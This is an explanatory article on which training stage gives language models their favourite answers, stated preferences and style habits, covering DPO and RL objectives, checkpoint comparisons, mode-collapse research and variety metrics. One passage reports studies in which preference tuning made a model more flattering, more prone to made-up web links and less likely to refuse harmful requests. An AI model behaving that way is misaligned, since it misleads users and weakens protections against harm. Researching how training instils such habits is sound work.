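# Which training stage gives a language model its tastes, stated preferences and habits of style?

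## What does each stage of training do, and what counts as a model's taste?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. A chat assistant is a language model that has gone through several rounds of training on different data. Chat assistants have favourite words, brands, metaphors and opinions, and they tend to give the same few answers to open questions that have hundreds of good ones. Developers rarely set out to produce these tastes, and researchers who have tried to trace them disagree about which round of training causes them.

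In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) put everyday questions to about a hundred models. The models usually answered ketchup when told to name a sauce, but pesto when told to choose one. Presumably nobody wrote training data to teach them this preference, so to find out where it came from, we need to know what data each stage of training uses and what its objective rewards.

### From raw text to assistant

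Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The network processes web pages, code, scientific papers and other documents, and each step adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the word that came next. Because the objective rewards only prediction, the network can pick up the tastes of the people who wrote the text and tie each taste to a kind of writing. Advice columns, for example, may favour one set of brands and encyclopaedia entries another. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer requests, so it may well follow a question with more questions.

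That boundary is blurry. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, trained a family of open models. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A "midtraining" phase then used 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and a third phase used long documents. The midtraining data includes instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for later stages, so a taste that appears in the Olmo 3 base model need not come from the open web.

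Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns the base model into something that answers. Developers collect requests with example answers and train the model to imitate the answers. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a request, $y$ is the example answer, $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of such examples, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it. The model's parameters are $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to answer $y$ after request $x$, which is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. An answer with a probability of 50 percent adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with a probability of 1 percent adds 4.6. The formula has no term for the quality of an answer, so the model is trained to imitate everything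 about the example, including its length and bold type as much as its facts.

Much of the example text now comes from other models, a practice known as distillation. The example answers for OLMo 3's reasoning line came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The team then filtered out, among other things, mentions of other developers and reasoning that reflected "Chinese political values". In this case at least, people made a deliberate decision about a model's opinions while cleaning SFT data.

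Preference tuning uses comparisons. For each request there are two answers, and a person or another model has judged one of them better. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that each answer has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of the first answer winning is $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The older procedure fits a separate reward model to the comparisons and then uses reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate model. Their method, DPO, minimises

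$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and the average now runs over the collection of comparisons. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, normally the SFT checkpoint, and $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the new model stays tied to the old one. The ratio $\rho(y)$ measures how far an answer has risen or fallen since the stage began. At the start both ratios equal 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69.

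The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the logarithms of the two ratios. With $\beta$ at 0.1, doubling the chosen answer's probability while halving the rejected one's brings the loss to about 0.63. Halving the chosen answer's probability while cutting the rejected one's to an eighth gives the same loss. In the second case, both answers lose probability to answers outside the pair. This is one way DPO can change a model's habits in directions that its data does not contain.

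Ettinger and colleagues ran a comparison that helps separate the effect of the training objective from that of the data. They trained a 7-billion-parameter SFT checkpoint to imitate answers by Qwen 3 32B, a model from Alibaba, and its average over ten benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they instead used Qwen's answers as the chosen half of DPO pairs, with answers from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B as the rejected half, the average rose to 72.9. Those benchmarks measure ability, so the result may not carry over to taste. But it is consistent with the DPO formula, which pushes a model along any systematic difference between the chosen and rejected answers, including one that nobody meant to teach.

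Length is the clearest example. Bigger models write longer answers, and judge models tend to favor longer answers. In about a fifth of the unfiltered OLMo 3 pairs, the chosen answer was more than 500 tokens longer than the rejected one, and models tuned on such pairs became wordy. The team therefore capped the difference at 100 tokens in the conversational part of the data.

The newest standard stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several answers to the same problem and a program checks each one, for instance by comparing the result with a known solution or by running code against tests. Training raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, the group provides no training signal, and the OLMo 3 team discards it. A problem that the model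 always solves therefore gives no signal about which solution reads better. Although a checkable reward doesn't directly train taste, style can still drift, because a way of writing that happens to accompany correct answers becomes more common along with them.

In practice, this stage often mixes different kinds of task. OLMo 3's final round includes ordinary chat requests as well as mathematics problems, and another language model scores the chat answers between 0 and 1. If a habit changes in that round, the cause may be the chat training rather than the mathematics problems.

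### How reward tilts the starting model

Reinforcement learning from a reward model usually carries a brake. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the answers the new model gives, so it grows as the new model moves away from the old. For a single request, setting the derivative with respect to each answer's probability to zero, while keeping the probabilities summing to one, makes $r(x,y) - \beta\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$ the same for every answer. Rearranged, that is

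$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The ideal result of training is the starting model, reweighted. Rafailov and colleagues obtained the DPO loss by solving this equation for $r$ and putting the result into the Bradley–Terry formula, where $Z(x)$ cancels, so DPO aims at the same endpoint.

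Suppose three answers start with probabilities of 40, 30 and 30 percent, the first earns 0.2 more reward than each of the others, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The first answer's weight grows by a factor of $e^{0.2/0.1}=e^2\approx 7.39$, from 0.40 to 2.96, while the others stay at 0.30 each. Dividing by the new total of 3.56 gives the first answer about 83 percent and the others about 8 percent each. A small difference in reward has turned a slight favourite into the default answer. With $\beta$ at 0.2, the first answer's share would be about 64 percent, and at 0.05 about 97 percent. The KL term is meant partly to preserve variety and prevent mode collapse, in which a model's answers concentrate on a few outputs. How well it does so depends heavily on $\beta$, which developers set largely by trial.

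Under this formula, answers with equal reward keep their old ratio, so a 40 to 30 preference between two equally rewarded sauces would remain. The formula also multiplies by the old probability, so an answer that started at exactly zero would stay there, but language models never assign exactly zero. With $\beta$ again at 0.1, an answer that started at one in a million would make up about half of all replies if it earned 1.4 more reward than everything else. Describing that as strengthening an old tendency or creating a new one is partly a choice of wording.

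The formula describes an endpoint that real training runs don't reach. It also doesn't strictly cover OLMo 3's reinforcement learning, because the team removed the KL term to allow larger changes. Without that term, nothing in the objective keeps the model close to where it started, so any distribution over the top-scoring answers scores equally well. The starting model still matters because it supplies the answers that get tried, and because training ends after a limited number of steps.

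### The models that researchers can inspect

Seeing what a stage did requires a stage checkpoint, a copy of the model saved when that stage ended. Few developers release them. OLMo 3 is the most complete release, with checkpoints and data for every stage and three series of models trained from one base model. Think writes out its reasoning before answering, Instruct answers directly, and RL-Zero is trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares thirteen checkpoints at the 7-billion-parameter size: the base, three each for Think and Instruct, and six RL-Zero variants.

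*Tulu 3* (2024), an earlier recipe from the same institute, introduced RLVR as a final stage. It starts from Llama 3.1, a base model whose pretraining text Meta has not released. *Zephyr* (2023) describes a shorter pipeline that applies distilled SFT and then DPO on AI feedback to Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model.

| Line | Starting point | SFT data | Preference data | Reinforcement learning |
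|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 Think | OLMo 3 base | About 2.3 million answers with reasoning, from two teacher models | About 200,000 pairs, large Qwen model over small one | About 105,000 prompts, checkable and judge-scored |
| OLMo 3 Instruct | Think's SFT checkpoint | About 2.2 million answers without reasoning, from several sources | About 260,000 pairs, part large-over-small and part GPT-judged | About 172,000 prompts, checkable and judge-scored |
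| OLMo 3 RL-Zero | OLMo 3 base | None | None | Separate runs for mathematics, code, instruction following and general use |
| Tulu 3 | Llama 3.1 base | Example requests and answers | Answers from 22 models, with GPT-4o's ratings | Checkable problems |
| Zephyr | Mistral-7B base | UltraChat dialogues | UltraFeedback, with AI ratings | None |

The second row is easy to misread because Instruct's SFT starts where Think's SFT ended. Comparing the OLMo 3 base model with the Instruct SFT checkpoint therefore shows the combined effect of two rounds of fine-tuning, on about 4.4 million examples in total.

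People also make judgements between the stages. Ettinger and colleagues chose among candidate checkpoints partly by reading their answers ("vibe tests"), and for Instruct they kept a more concise model even though wordier candidates scored higher on some benchmarks. That decision shaped the published model's style, although it was not part of any loss function.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish no comparable series for their leading models, so most of the evidence on stages comes from open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, and much of it from one institute. Parikh notes that the three staged pipelines in the brand study share much of their recipe, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement among three independent laboratories would be. The switch to a recommended brand appears in models from every major laboratory, but the claim that it develops the same way in those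 models rests on analogy.

### Three things that go by the name of taste

The first thing researchers measure is variety, or how many different replies a model gives when asked the same open question many times. Variety in wording and variety in content can change separately. Karouzos and colleagues found that later OLMo 3 checkpoints often used more varied wording than the base model, while the content of their answers was more similar.

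Stated preferences are what a model says it likes, would choose or would recommend, including its opinions on contested questions. A model can be consistent in these while its other behavior varies widely. Its stated preferences may also differ from its revealed preferences, which are the choices it makes when they have an effect, such as determining which task it does next.

Habits of style show up without anyone asking about them. They include answer length, bold type, stock metaphors and words the model uses far more often than human writers do.

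Separating the three resolves some apparent contradictions. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked open checkpoints for one-word answers in 96 categories. In the two OLMo pipelines and Tulu 3, the largest move towards the answers other models give came at SFT. Parikh's brand study, on the same three pipelines, found that recommended brands changed mainly at DPO. Both findings can be right, because giving a more conventional answer when asked to name a tree and recommending different running shoes are different changes and need not happen in the same stage.

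### Installed, revealed or amplified

The other source of disagreement is whether training reveals, amplifies or installs a tendency. Suppose an assistant answers "oak" nine times in ten when asked for a tree. Three different histories could produce this same behaviour. If the base model would already have chosen oak that often once prompted in a way that got it to answer, SFT has *revealed* the tendency. If the base model chose oak six times in ten, later training has *amplified* it. If the base model was no more likely to choose oak than any other tree, later training has *installed* it.

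The word census contains something close to revealing, amplification and installation in a single model, OLMo 3.1 32B. Given a short list of answers that other models favour, the base model already ranked the most popular one first in 68 percent of categories, against 17 percent by chance. SFT did not change that figure, which looks like revealing. Over the same step, the popular answer's share of the probability on the list rose from 0.44 to 0.58, which is amplification. When Parikh asked for any word, the base model never produced "serendipity" in 199 attempts, while the SFT checkpoint produced it 27 times in 198. That looks like installation, but zero in 199 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5 percent. If the base model's rate were that high, SFT would have amplified an existing tendency roughly ninefold.

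Researchers also disagree about how much training counts as a fair test. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, conclude that SFT data can reveal and amplify a favourite metaphor but cannot introduce one. In their experiments, one implausible example among roughly a thousand did not take hold, but five to seven copies of it did. Their conclusion is therefore about small doses, which they defend as the relevant case because many favourite answers never occur in the fine-tuning data.

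None of the three verbs describes distillation well. If a student model picks up a favourite word from a teacher's example answers, SFT installed the word in the student. But the teacher picked it up at some point in its own training run, and the checkpoints from that run may never have been released.

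## How can the effect of one stage be measured?

A training stage gave a model its taste for oak if the model would answer differently had that stage been missing or different. Researchers can test this on open models by comparing checkpoints, reading output probabilities, retraining with something changed, applying several training recipes to several base models, or searching the training data. These methods support different kinds of conclusions.

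### Comparing checkpoints

The easiest method is to give the same prompts to every stage checkpoint of one model and find the step where the answers change. If oak's share of the answers rises from 55 percent after SFT to 90 percent after DPO, something between those two checkpoints raised it. The comparison can't show which part of the stage caused the change, because the loss function, the requests and the judge that ranked the answers all changed together. It also doesn't show that DPO was necessary, since more SFT on different examples might have had the same effect.

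The step from the base model to the SFT checkpoint is the hardest to interpret, because the base model has not learned to answer questions.

### Why base models are hard to question

A language model's answers to survey questions can reflect the order of the options instead of an opinion. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave three untuned base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls, with two to five numbered options each. They recorded the option number with the highest probability as the model's answer. In every set of questions, each model picked the first option at least 94.9 percent of the time, and in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and question set, the model picked it every time.

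Liu and colleagues therefore left the base models out of their analysis of values. They also began every training path with SFT, which taught the models to reply with an option number. That was reasonable, but as a result their experiments can show only how later training changes an opinion, not whether the base model already leaned toward it.

A completion prompt gets around the problem by turning the question into a sentence for the model to finish. In Parikh's brand study, Tulu 3's base model continued "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 samples, and "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10 of 20. Base models are good at continuing text, but the wording of the prompt affects what kind of text they produce. The Firefox result is evidence about which browser the model associates with written recommendations, and a different opening could give a different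 favourite.

A few-shot prompt puts several solved examples before the real question, so that the model continues the pattern and answers in the same format, without any change to the model itself. However, the examples also influence which answers the model gives. Answering "rose" for a flower and "hammer" for a tool suggests that the most obvious answer is wanted, while "larkspur" and "awl" suggest the opposite. Researchers can't remove this influence, but they can rotate the examples and report how much the results vary.

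The third option is to skip written answers altogether. In a log-probability readout, the researcher fixes a list of possible answers and reads how probable the model makes each one. This works at every stage, and it picks up changes too small to alter the top answer. It has its own biases:

- An answer that isn't on the list can't show up.
- A long name tends to get a lower probability than a short one, simply because it has more tokens. Parikh's main comparisons avoid this by following the same brands from stage to stage.
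- A model may favour whichever answer comes first.

The usual way to correct for the effect of position is to show the list in both orders and average the results. Suppose a model favours brand X over brand Y by 3 to 1, and being listed first multiplies a brand's odds by 30. When X is first, its odds are 90 to 1, or 98.9 percent. When Y is first, X's odds are 1 to 10, or 9.1 percent. The average is 54 percent, which still favours X but is far below the 75 percent that 3 to 1 odds imply. If later training only cut the position effect from 30 to 3, the average would rise to 70 percent with no change in preference. Averaging the logarithms of the odds would recover 3 to 1 in both cases, as long as position multiplies the odds by the same factor in each order.

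The brand study averages the picks over both orders, so a weakening position effect could account for some of the rise at DPO. It probably can't account for all of it, because Parikh also asked for recommendations without a list, and those moved the same way at DPO in all three pipelines.

Probabilities and written answers can also disagree. When Parikh used lists written by OLMo 3 7B's own SFT checkpoint, the log-probability share of the recommended brands rose from 37 to 51 percent at DPO and then stayed level. Their share of the model's written picks rose only from 34 to 36 percent at DPO, then reached 42 percent after reinforcement learning. The two measures therefore place most of the increase at different stages. Written answers are the better guide to what users will see, while probabilities are more likely to reveal a tendency early.

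### Changing the training itself

Researchers can measure what a stage contributes by training again with something changed. The most drastic change is to skip stages entirely. OLMo 3's RL-Zero series, for example, skips SFT and DPO. Karouzos and colleagues used that series to test whether reinforcement learning alone makes a model's answers less varied, and found that it mostly didn't. But skipping a stage also removes the abilities it teaches. On grade-school math problems, the RL-Zero models got between 50 and 61 percent right on the first try, against 93 percent for the Think model, so the two groups differ in much more than the variety of their answers.

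A less drastic intervention is to keep every stage and change some of the data. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci, OLMo 3's post-training data. They rewrote the answers to 5 percent of the SFT requests to show a particular trait, such as cheerfulness, overconfidence or a habit of bringing up goblins. They also wrote new answer pairs for 5 percent of the DPO requests, with the trait only in the preferred answer. The trained models showed the traits, which proves that a small share of such data can produce a habit, but not that a habit in some other model arose that way.

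Failed interventions are harder to interpret. Fortier and colleagues added a single odd metaphor to a small fine-tuning set, and the fine-tuned model did not adopt it. However, they used one base model and changed individual examples, without testing a shift in the data as a whole. They note that production datasets, which are orders of magnitude larger, may behave differently.

### Crossing base models with recipes

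Changing one stage of one model shows what that change does to that model. To see whether the result carries over, researchers need several base models and several recipes in every combination. Here is an invented example, with the rate at which each finished model recommends brand X:

| | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 70% | 50% |
| Base model B | 40% | 20% |

Replacing base model B with A adds 30 points under either recipe. Replacing recipe 2 with recipe 1 adds 20 points with either base model. The base model accounts for 30 of the 50 points between the lowest and highest rates, and the recipe accounts for the other 20.

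If the 20 percent were 45 instead, recipe 1 would still add 20 points for base model A, but it would subtract 5 for B. Switching from base model B to A now adds 30 points under recipe 1 and only 5 under recipe 2. The effects interact, so the credit for each part depends on the order in which we make the changes. Going from B with recipe 2 to A with recipe 1 raises the rate by 25 points. If we change the base model first, that change adds 5 points and the recipe adds 20. If we change the recipe first, that change subtracts 5 points and the base model adds 30.

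Averaging over both orders credits 17.5 points to the base model and 7.5 to the recipe. This is the Shapley value, a sensible convention from game theory for dividing credit, but no two models in the example differ by 17.5 points. Nobody can say how much of this taste comes from pretraining without specifying the base model and the recipe to compare against.

Whether effects add up also depends on the scale. The effects in the original table add up exactly in percentage points. But recipe 1 multiplies the odds of recommending X by 2.33 for base model A and by 2.67 for B, so a study that reported log-odds would find a small interaction in the same four numbers.

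Liu and colleagues used this design with three base models and five training paths. How strongly the finished models exaggerated the majority opinion in their training data depended more on the path than on the base model. This is better evidence than any single pipeline could give, but the three models were of similar size. Every path also started with SFT on opinion questions, which may have removed some differences between the base models before the later stages began.

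### Why the order of stages matters

Comparing checkpoints can credit an early stage with a change that a later stage would also have made. Suppose SFT raises the rate of some habit from 10 to 90 percent, and DPO applied to the same starting model would have done the same. If SFT runs first, as is usual, the comparison attributes 80 points to SFT and at most 10 to DPO. If DPO ran first, those figures would be reversed.

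Liu and colleagues directly tested the effect of the order of training stages. After SFT, they trained some models with DPO and then GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that compares several sampled answers to the same prompt. They trained others with GRPO and then DPO. The models exaggerated the majority opinion strongly when DPO came last, and least when GRPO followed DPO.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the final GRPO stage had little effect because DPO had left the models so confident that their sampled answers were nearly all the same, which gave GRPO little to learn from. If so, the small effect depends on the earlier DPO stage and does not show that GRPO has little influence on opinions in general.

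### Searching the training data

Comparing checkpoints can show when a habit appeared, but a developer who wants to remove it needs to know which examples or rewards caused it. One approach is to search the training data. Parikh searched OLMo 3's fine-tuning data for "serendipity", which many models often give when asked to pick any word, and found it in 395 of 2.15 million SFT examples. Some of those examples show an assistant using a made-up tool that returns random words, and "serendipity" was the word it returned most often, 21 times. Those 21 examples may have contributed to the habit, but confirming that would require removing them and training again.

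A search that finds nothing is even weaker evidence. Parikh found almost no recommendations of the relevant brands in OLMo 3's 260,000 preference pairs. The brand that models tend to pick appeared three times in chosen answers and once in rejected ones. This makes direct copying unlikely, but the preference could still arise indirectly, for example from pairs that reward a specialist's tone of voice, which a search for brand names can't find.

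Bhalla and colleagues developed a way to search for concepts instead of words. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a short list of active features drawn from a large dictionary. Many features correspond to something people can recognise, such as religious discussion or a style of formatting. They grouped features that tend to be active together, then compared the chosen and rejected answers in the DPO data.

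They first sorted the preference pairs by topic, using the features of both answers and ignoring which one had won. Then they checked which features were more common in the winning answers than in the losing ones. For each topic, they subtracted the average difference in the rest of the data to remove general effects, such as winning answers being longer. They kept a result only if it had the same sign in both halves of the data.

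This produced a list of predictions about what DPO would teach. Bhalla and colleagues then ran the DPO training and compared the answers of the SFT and DPO checkpoints. The predictions accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in how much different groups of features changed (an $R^2$ of 0.9). Narrower predictions about particular kinds of request had an $R^2$ of 0.58. Many of those kinds made up only about 0.1 percent of the data, so the model had few examples of them to learn from.

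The method indicated that parts of the preference data reward complying with unsafe requests, and the DPO checkpoint did refuse fewer harmful requests than the SFT checkpoint. Overall, the results are strong evidence that much of what DPO changes can be predicted from its data before training. However, the test requests for the $R^2$ figures came from the same dataset, so the predictions may be less accurate for other kinds of requests.

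Predicting a change is easier than isolating its cause. Bhalla and colleagues tried to stop the model from picking up one formatting habit at a time: bold type, em dashes, emoji, horizontal lines or tables. Their methods included filtering the relevant tokens out of the training data and subtracting a score for the habit from the reward. Most methods also reduced the other habits. The model seems to have learned something closer to a general taste for heavy formatting. If so, its use of em dashes may have no separate cause.

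Rarer behaviours were even harder to reduce. The team chose four, including flattery in answers about speculative physics and made-up web links on sensitive topics. Their best interventions reduced all four on average, but only the reduction in made-up links was statistically reliable. When they removed examples of fan fiction with questionable content from the DPO data, DPO still made the behaviour more common. They then found a much larger group of such examples in the SFT data. They attribute this to SFT teaching the behaviour and DPO strengthening it through related examples. A checkpoint comparison would have correctly shown that the behaviour increased during DPO, but cleaning only the DPO data would not have prevented the increase.

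### Measuring variety

Whatever the study's design, a claim that answers became less varied needs a numerical measure of variety. The simplest measures count words. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words, and the distinct n-gram score is the number of different n-grams divided by the total number of n-grams. The answers "the old oak" and "the tall oak" contain six words, four of them different, so their score for single words is 0.67. Their four two-word runs are all different, so their score for two-word runs is 1. Longer texts repeat more n-grams by chance, so Karouzos and colleagues instead divide the number of distinct n-grams by the number that random drawing would produce.

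To compare meanings, researchers often use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 when they point the same way and about 0 when the texts are unrelated. For $K$ answers with embeddings $e_1,\dots,e_K$, the mean pairwise embedding distance is

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

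Take three answers, two identical and the third unrelated to them. The three similarities are 1, 0 and 0, so the distance is 0.67.

The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of different answers. It arranges them in a $K \times K$ table, divides every entry by $K$, and takes the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the result, which add up to 1. The score is

$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

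For the same three answers, the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the Vendi score is 1.89, slightly below 2 because one of the two distinct answers appears twice. Karouzos and colleagues point out that the Vendi score and the embedding distance use the same similarities, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

Embedding distances can also reflect form rather than content. In a pilot for the word census, Parikh found that Ernie 4.5 looked like the clearest outlier in the group on an embedding measure, but the distance came from its long-windedness and formatting. When limited to one word, Ernie gave more conventional answers than most of the group.

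Another approach is to group answers into clusters by meaning and count the clusters. "A dog", "a hound" and "a cat" make two clusters. A common way to decide whether two answers mean the same thing is to use a classifier that predicts whether one sentence implies another. Two answers go in the same cluster if each implies the other.

For one-word answers, exact counting is enough. If answer $a$ makes up a share $p_a$ of a model's replies, their entropy is

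$$H = -\sum_a p_a \log_2 p_a$$

The entropy of eight replies is 1.5 bits if four are "oak", two are "pine" and two are "birch", and zero if all eight are "oak".

Entropy describes how much a model varies, but not whether its answers are unusual. For that, Parikh uses answer surprisal, which compares each answer with the pooled answers of all the other models:

$$s(a) = -\log_2 \frac{n_a + 1}{N + V}$$

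Here $n_a$ is the number of times other models gave the answer, $N$ is the total number of their answers, and $V$ is the number of different answers, including any that only this model gave. Suppose the other models gave 800 answers when asked for a tree, and $V$ is 10. If "oak" appeared 760 times, it scores 0.09 bits. If "larch" appeared 7 times, it scores 6.66 bits, and a tree that no other model named scores 9.66 bits. A model can have both low entropy and high surprisal. For example, when asked for a cheese, Claude Fable 5 answered "gouda" in all eight runs, which is consistent but not the usual answer.

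Surprisal also shows why the base model matters so much. For OLMo 3.1 32B, it fell from 5.88 bits in the base model to 2.44 after SFT. Parikh warns that part of this drop comes from the model learning to answer at all, because text that continues the prompt instead of answering it counts as a very unusual answer.

Measures of wording and of meaning can move in opposite directions, as these two invented sets of answers show:

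| Answers to "Give me a metaphor for time" | Distinct words | Meaning clusters |
|---|---|---|
| "Time is a river" / "Hours flow past like water" / "We drift along its current" | 14 of 14 | 1 |
| "Time is a river" / "Time is a thief" / "Time is a judge" | 6 of 12 | 3 |

Something like the first row happens in practice. For story-writing prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that the adjusted n-gram score rose from 0.23 in the OLMo 3 base model to 0.80 in the final Think model, while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Part of the rise in the n-gram score may be due to the base model getting stuck repeating itself, which would make its score very low.

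### Settings that look like training effects

Models sample their answers from a probability distribution, and the temperature setting controls how random the sampling is. A token with probability $p$ at temperature 1 has a probability proportional to $p^{1/T}$ at temperature $T$. If two one-token answers have probabilities of 60 and 40 percent at temperature 1, the first answer's probability rises to 66 percent at temperature 0.6 and approaches 100 percent as the temperature approaches 0. Two checkpoints sampled at different temperatures can therefore differ in variety for reasons unrelated to training.

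Karouzos and colleagues sampled from all their models at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended temperature for the OLMo 3 base model is 1.0. They found that the base model's embedding distance was 11 percent lower at 0.6 than at 1.0. That difference is small compared with the average drop of 62 percent between the base model and the first Think checkpoint.

With commercial models, researchers may not be able to control the temperature. When Parikh requested temperature 0 from 105 models, 47 showed no drop in variety, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onwards. Where the setting did work, it sometimes changed a model's score greatly. WizardLM-2 went from one of the most unusual models in the census, at 3.04 bits, to the most conventional, at 0.94, because its most probable answers were ordinary and its unusual ones came from wide sampling.

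Chat templates cause a similar problem. A chat template is the fixed text, including special markers, that surrounds a request before it reaches a tuned model. Base models have generally not learned to use one, so researchers usually give them plain text. Comparing a base model with its SFT checkpoint then changes both the prompt and the model. Running the SFT checkpoint on the plain-text prompt as well would show how much of the difference comes from the template.

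Many recent models reason before they answer, and the default setting varies. Parikh tested 25 models that let users turn reasoning off. Their average surprisal was 1.54 bits with default settings and 2.10 with reasoning off, so some of their conventionality came from the default settings. Karouzos and colleagues tried something similar with OLMo 3's Think models, inserting an empty block of reasoning before the answer. The answers became less accurate but, on most tasks, no more varied. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Parikh measured how usual one-word answers were, while Karouzos and colleagues measured the variation among longer answers.

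The computer that runs the model can also affect the result. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning scored 3.57 bits on Parikh's own machine, at reduced numerical precision, and 1.90 bits through a commercial service. This is a good reason to compare stages only within one pipeline and on one set-up.

### How certain is a difference between stages?

Asking one question 200 times gives a precise answer about that question but very little information about others. It is better to estimate uncertainty by treating the questions as the sample. Parikh does this with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new set of categories at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result each time. The middle 90 percent of these results form the interval. For Tulu 3, the brand study estimates a shift of 11 points at DPO, with an interval from 6 to 16. This interval accounts for variation across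 categories of the same kind, but not across different ways of asking.

It also leaves out the randomness of training itself. Training the same model again with the examples in a different order could produce somewhat different tastes, and questioning one set of checkpoints can't measure that variation. Liu and colleagues repeated all five of their training paths with two more random seeds and still found that the models exaggerated the majority opinion. This was practical because their training sets held at most 2,500 examples. Repeating a pipeline like OLMo 3's, with millions of examples, takes far more computation, so most claims about its stages rest on a single training run.

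## At which stage do a model's answers become less varied?

Chat models usually give a narrower range of answers than the base models they came from. Researchers have blamed reinforcement learning, DPO and SFT at different times. In OLMo 3, the best-documented pipeline, most of the variety disappeared in the first round of SFT, before any training on preference data. SFT seems to have reduced variety much less in other pipelines, though in at least one of them the result depends on how variety is measured.

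### How reinforcement learning became the suspect

The question goes back to Janus's blog post *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022). Janus, then a researcher at the company Conjecture, had noticed that text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model tuned to follow instructions, kept giving nearly the same replies. When Janus asked whether bugs are real, the model produced the reply that there was no one answer, often giving the next word a probability above 99 percent. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it was most likely to give 97, while an untuned OpenAI model called davinci gave the numbers fairly even probabilities, with 42 slightly more likely. When Janus rewrote sentences in the middle of the reply about bugs and let the model continue, the text usually returned to almost the same ending.

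OpenAI had trained this model with SFT, not reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward model fitted to people's comparisons. Janus had blamed RLHF for the lack of variety, but acknowledged in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* that OpenAI had not used it on this model. The SFT data consisted of answers written by people and model outputs that human raters had given top marks. Those outputs came from a mix of earlier models, most of them probably tuned already, so SFT may have copied a habit that began in those models.

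A 2023 follow-up, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, tried the random-number prompt on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. Its answers did not cluster on 97. Across four such prompts, the untuned model's answers were not consistently more varied than those of the tuned models. One reader objected that the entropy of the next word may not measure the sameness that people notice. A model whose stories all end at a wedding party can still word them in many ways.

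Larger studies then pointed back to the reward stage. In 2023, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues compared SFT and RLHF versions of two base models and found the RLHF versions clearly less varied. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) note in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that this difference appeared in summaries but not to any meaningful degree in following instructions. Hamilton (2024), in *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, drew 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models and found that successive versions of GPT-3 were less and less able to write as different kinds of author. By 2025, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, presented it as established that RLHF and DPO reduce variety and SFT does not.

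Other results didn't fit that pattern. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony and colleagues, 2024) found that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reward-based tuning affect next-word probabilities and the variety of whole answers differently. In 2025, West and Potts reported that base models gave more varied answers than tuned ones in tests of randomness and creativity. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (Dang and colleagues, 2025) found that variety fell during SFT. As SFT made a model more likely to solve a problem on its first attempt, the model's chance of solving it at least once in several attempts fell quickly, and later reinforcement learning did not restore it.

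These studies used different models, tasks and training data, so their findings could all be correct for the cases they examined. Testing that required checkpoints from training pipelines that used the same procedure on different data.

### The same procedure with different data

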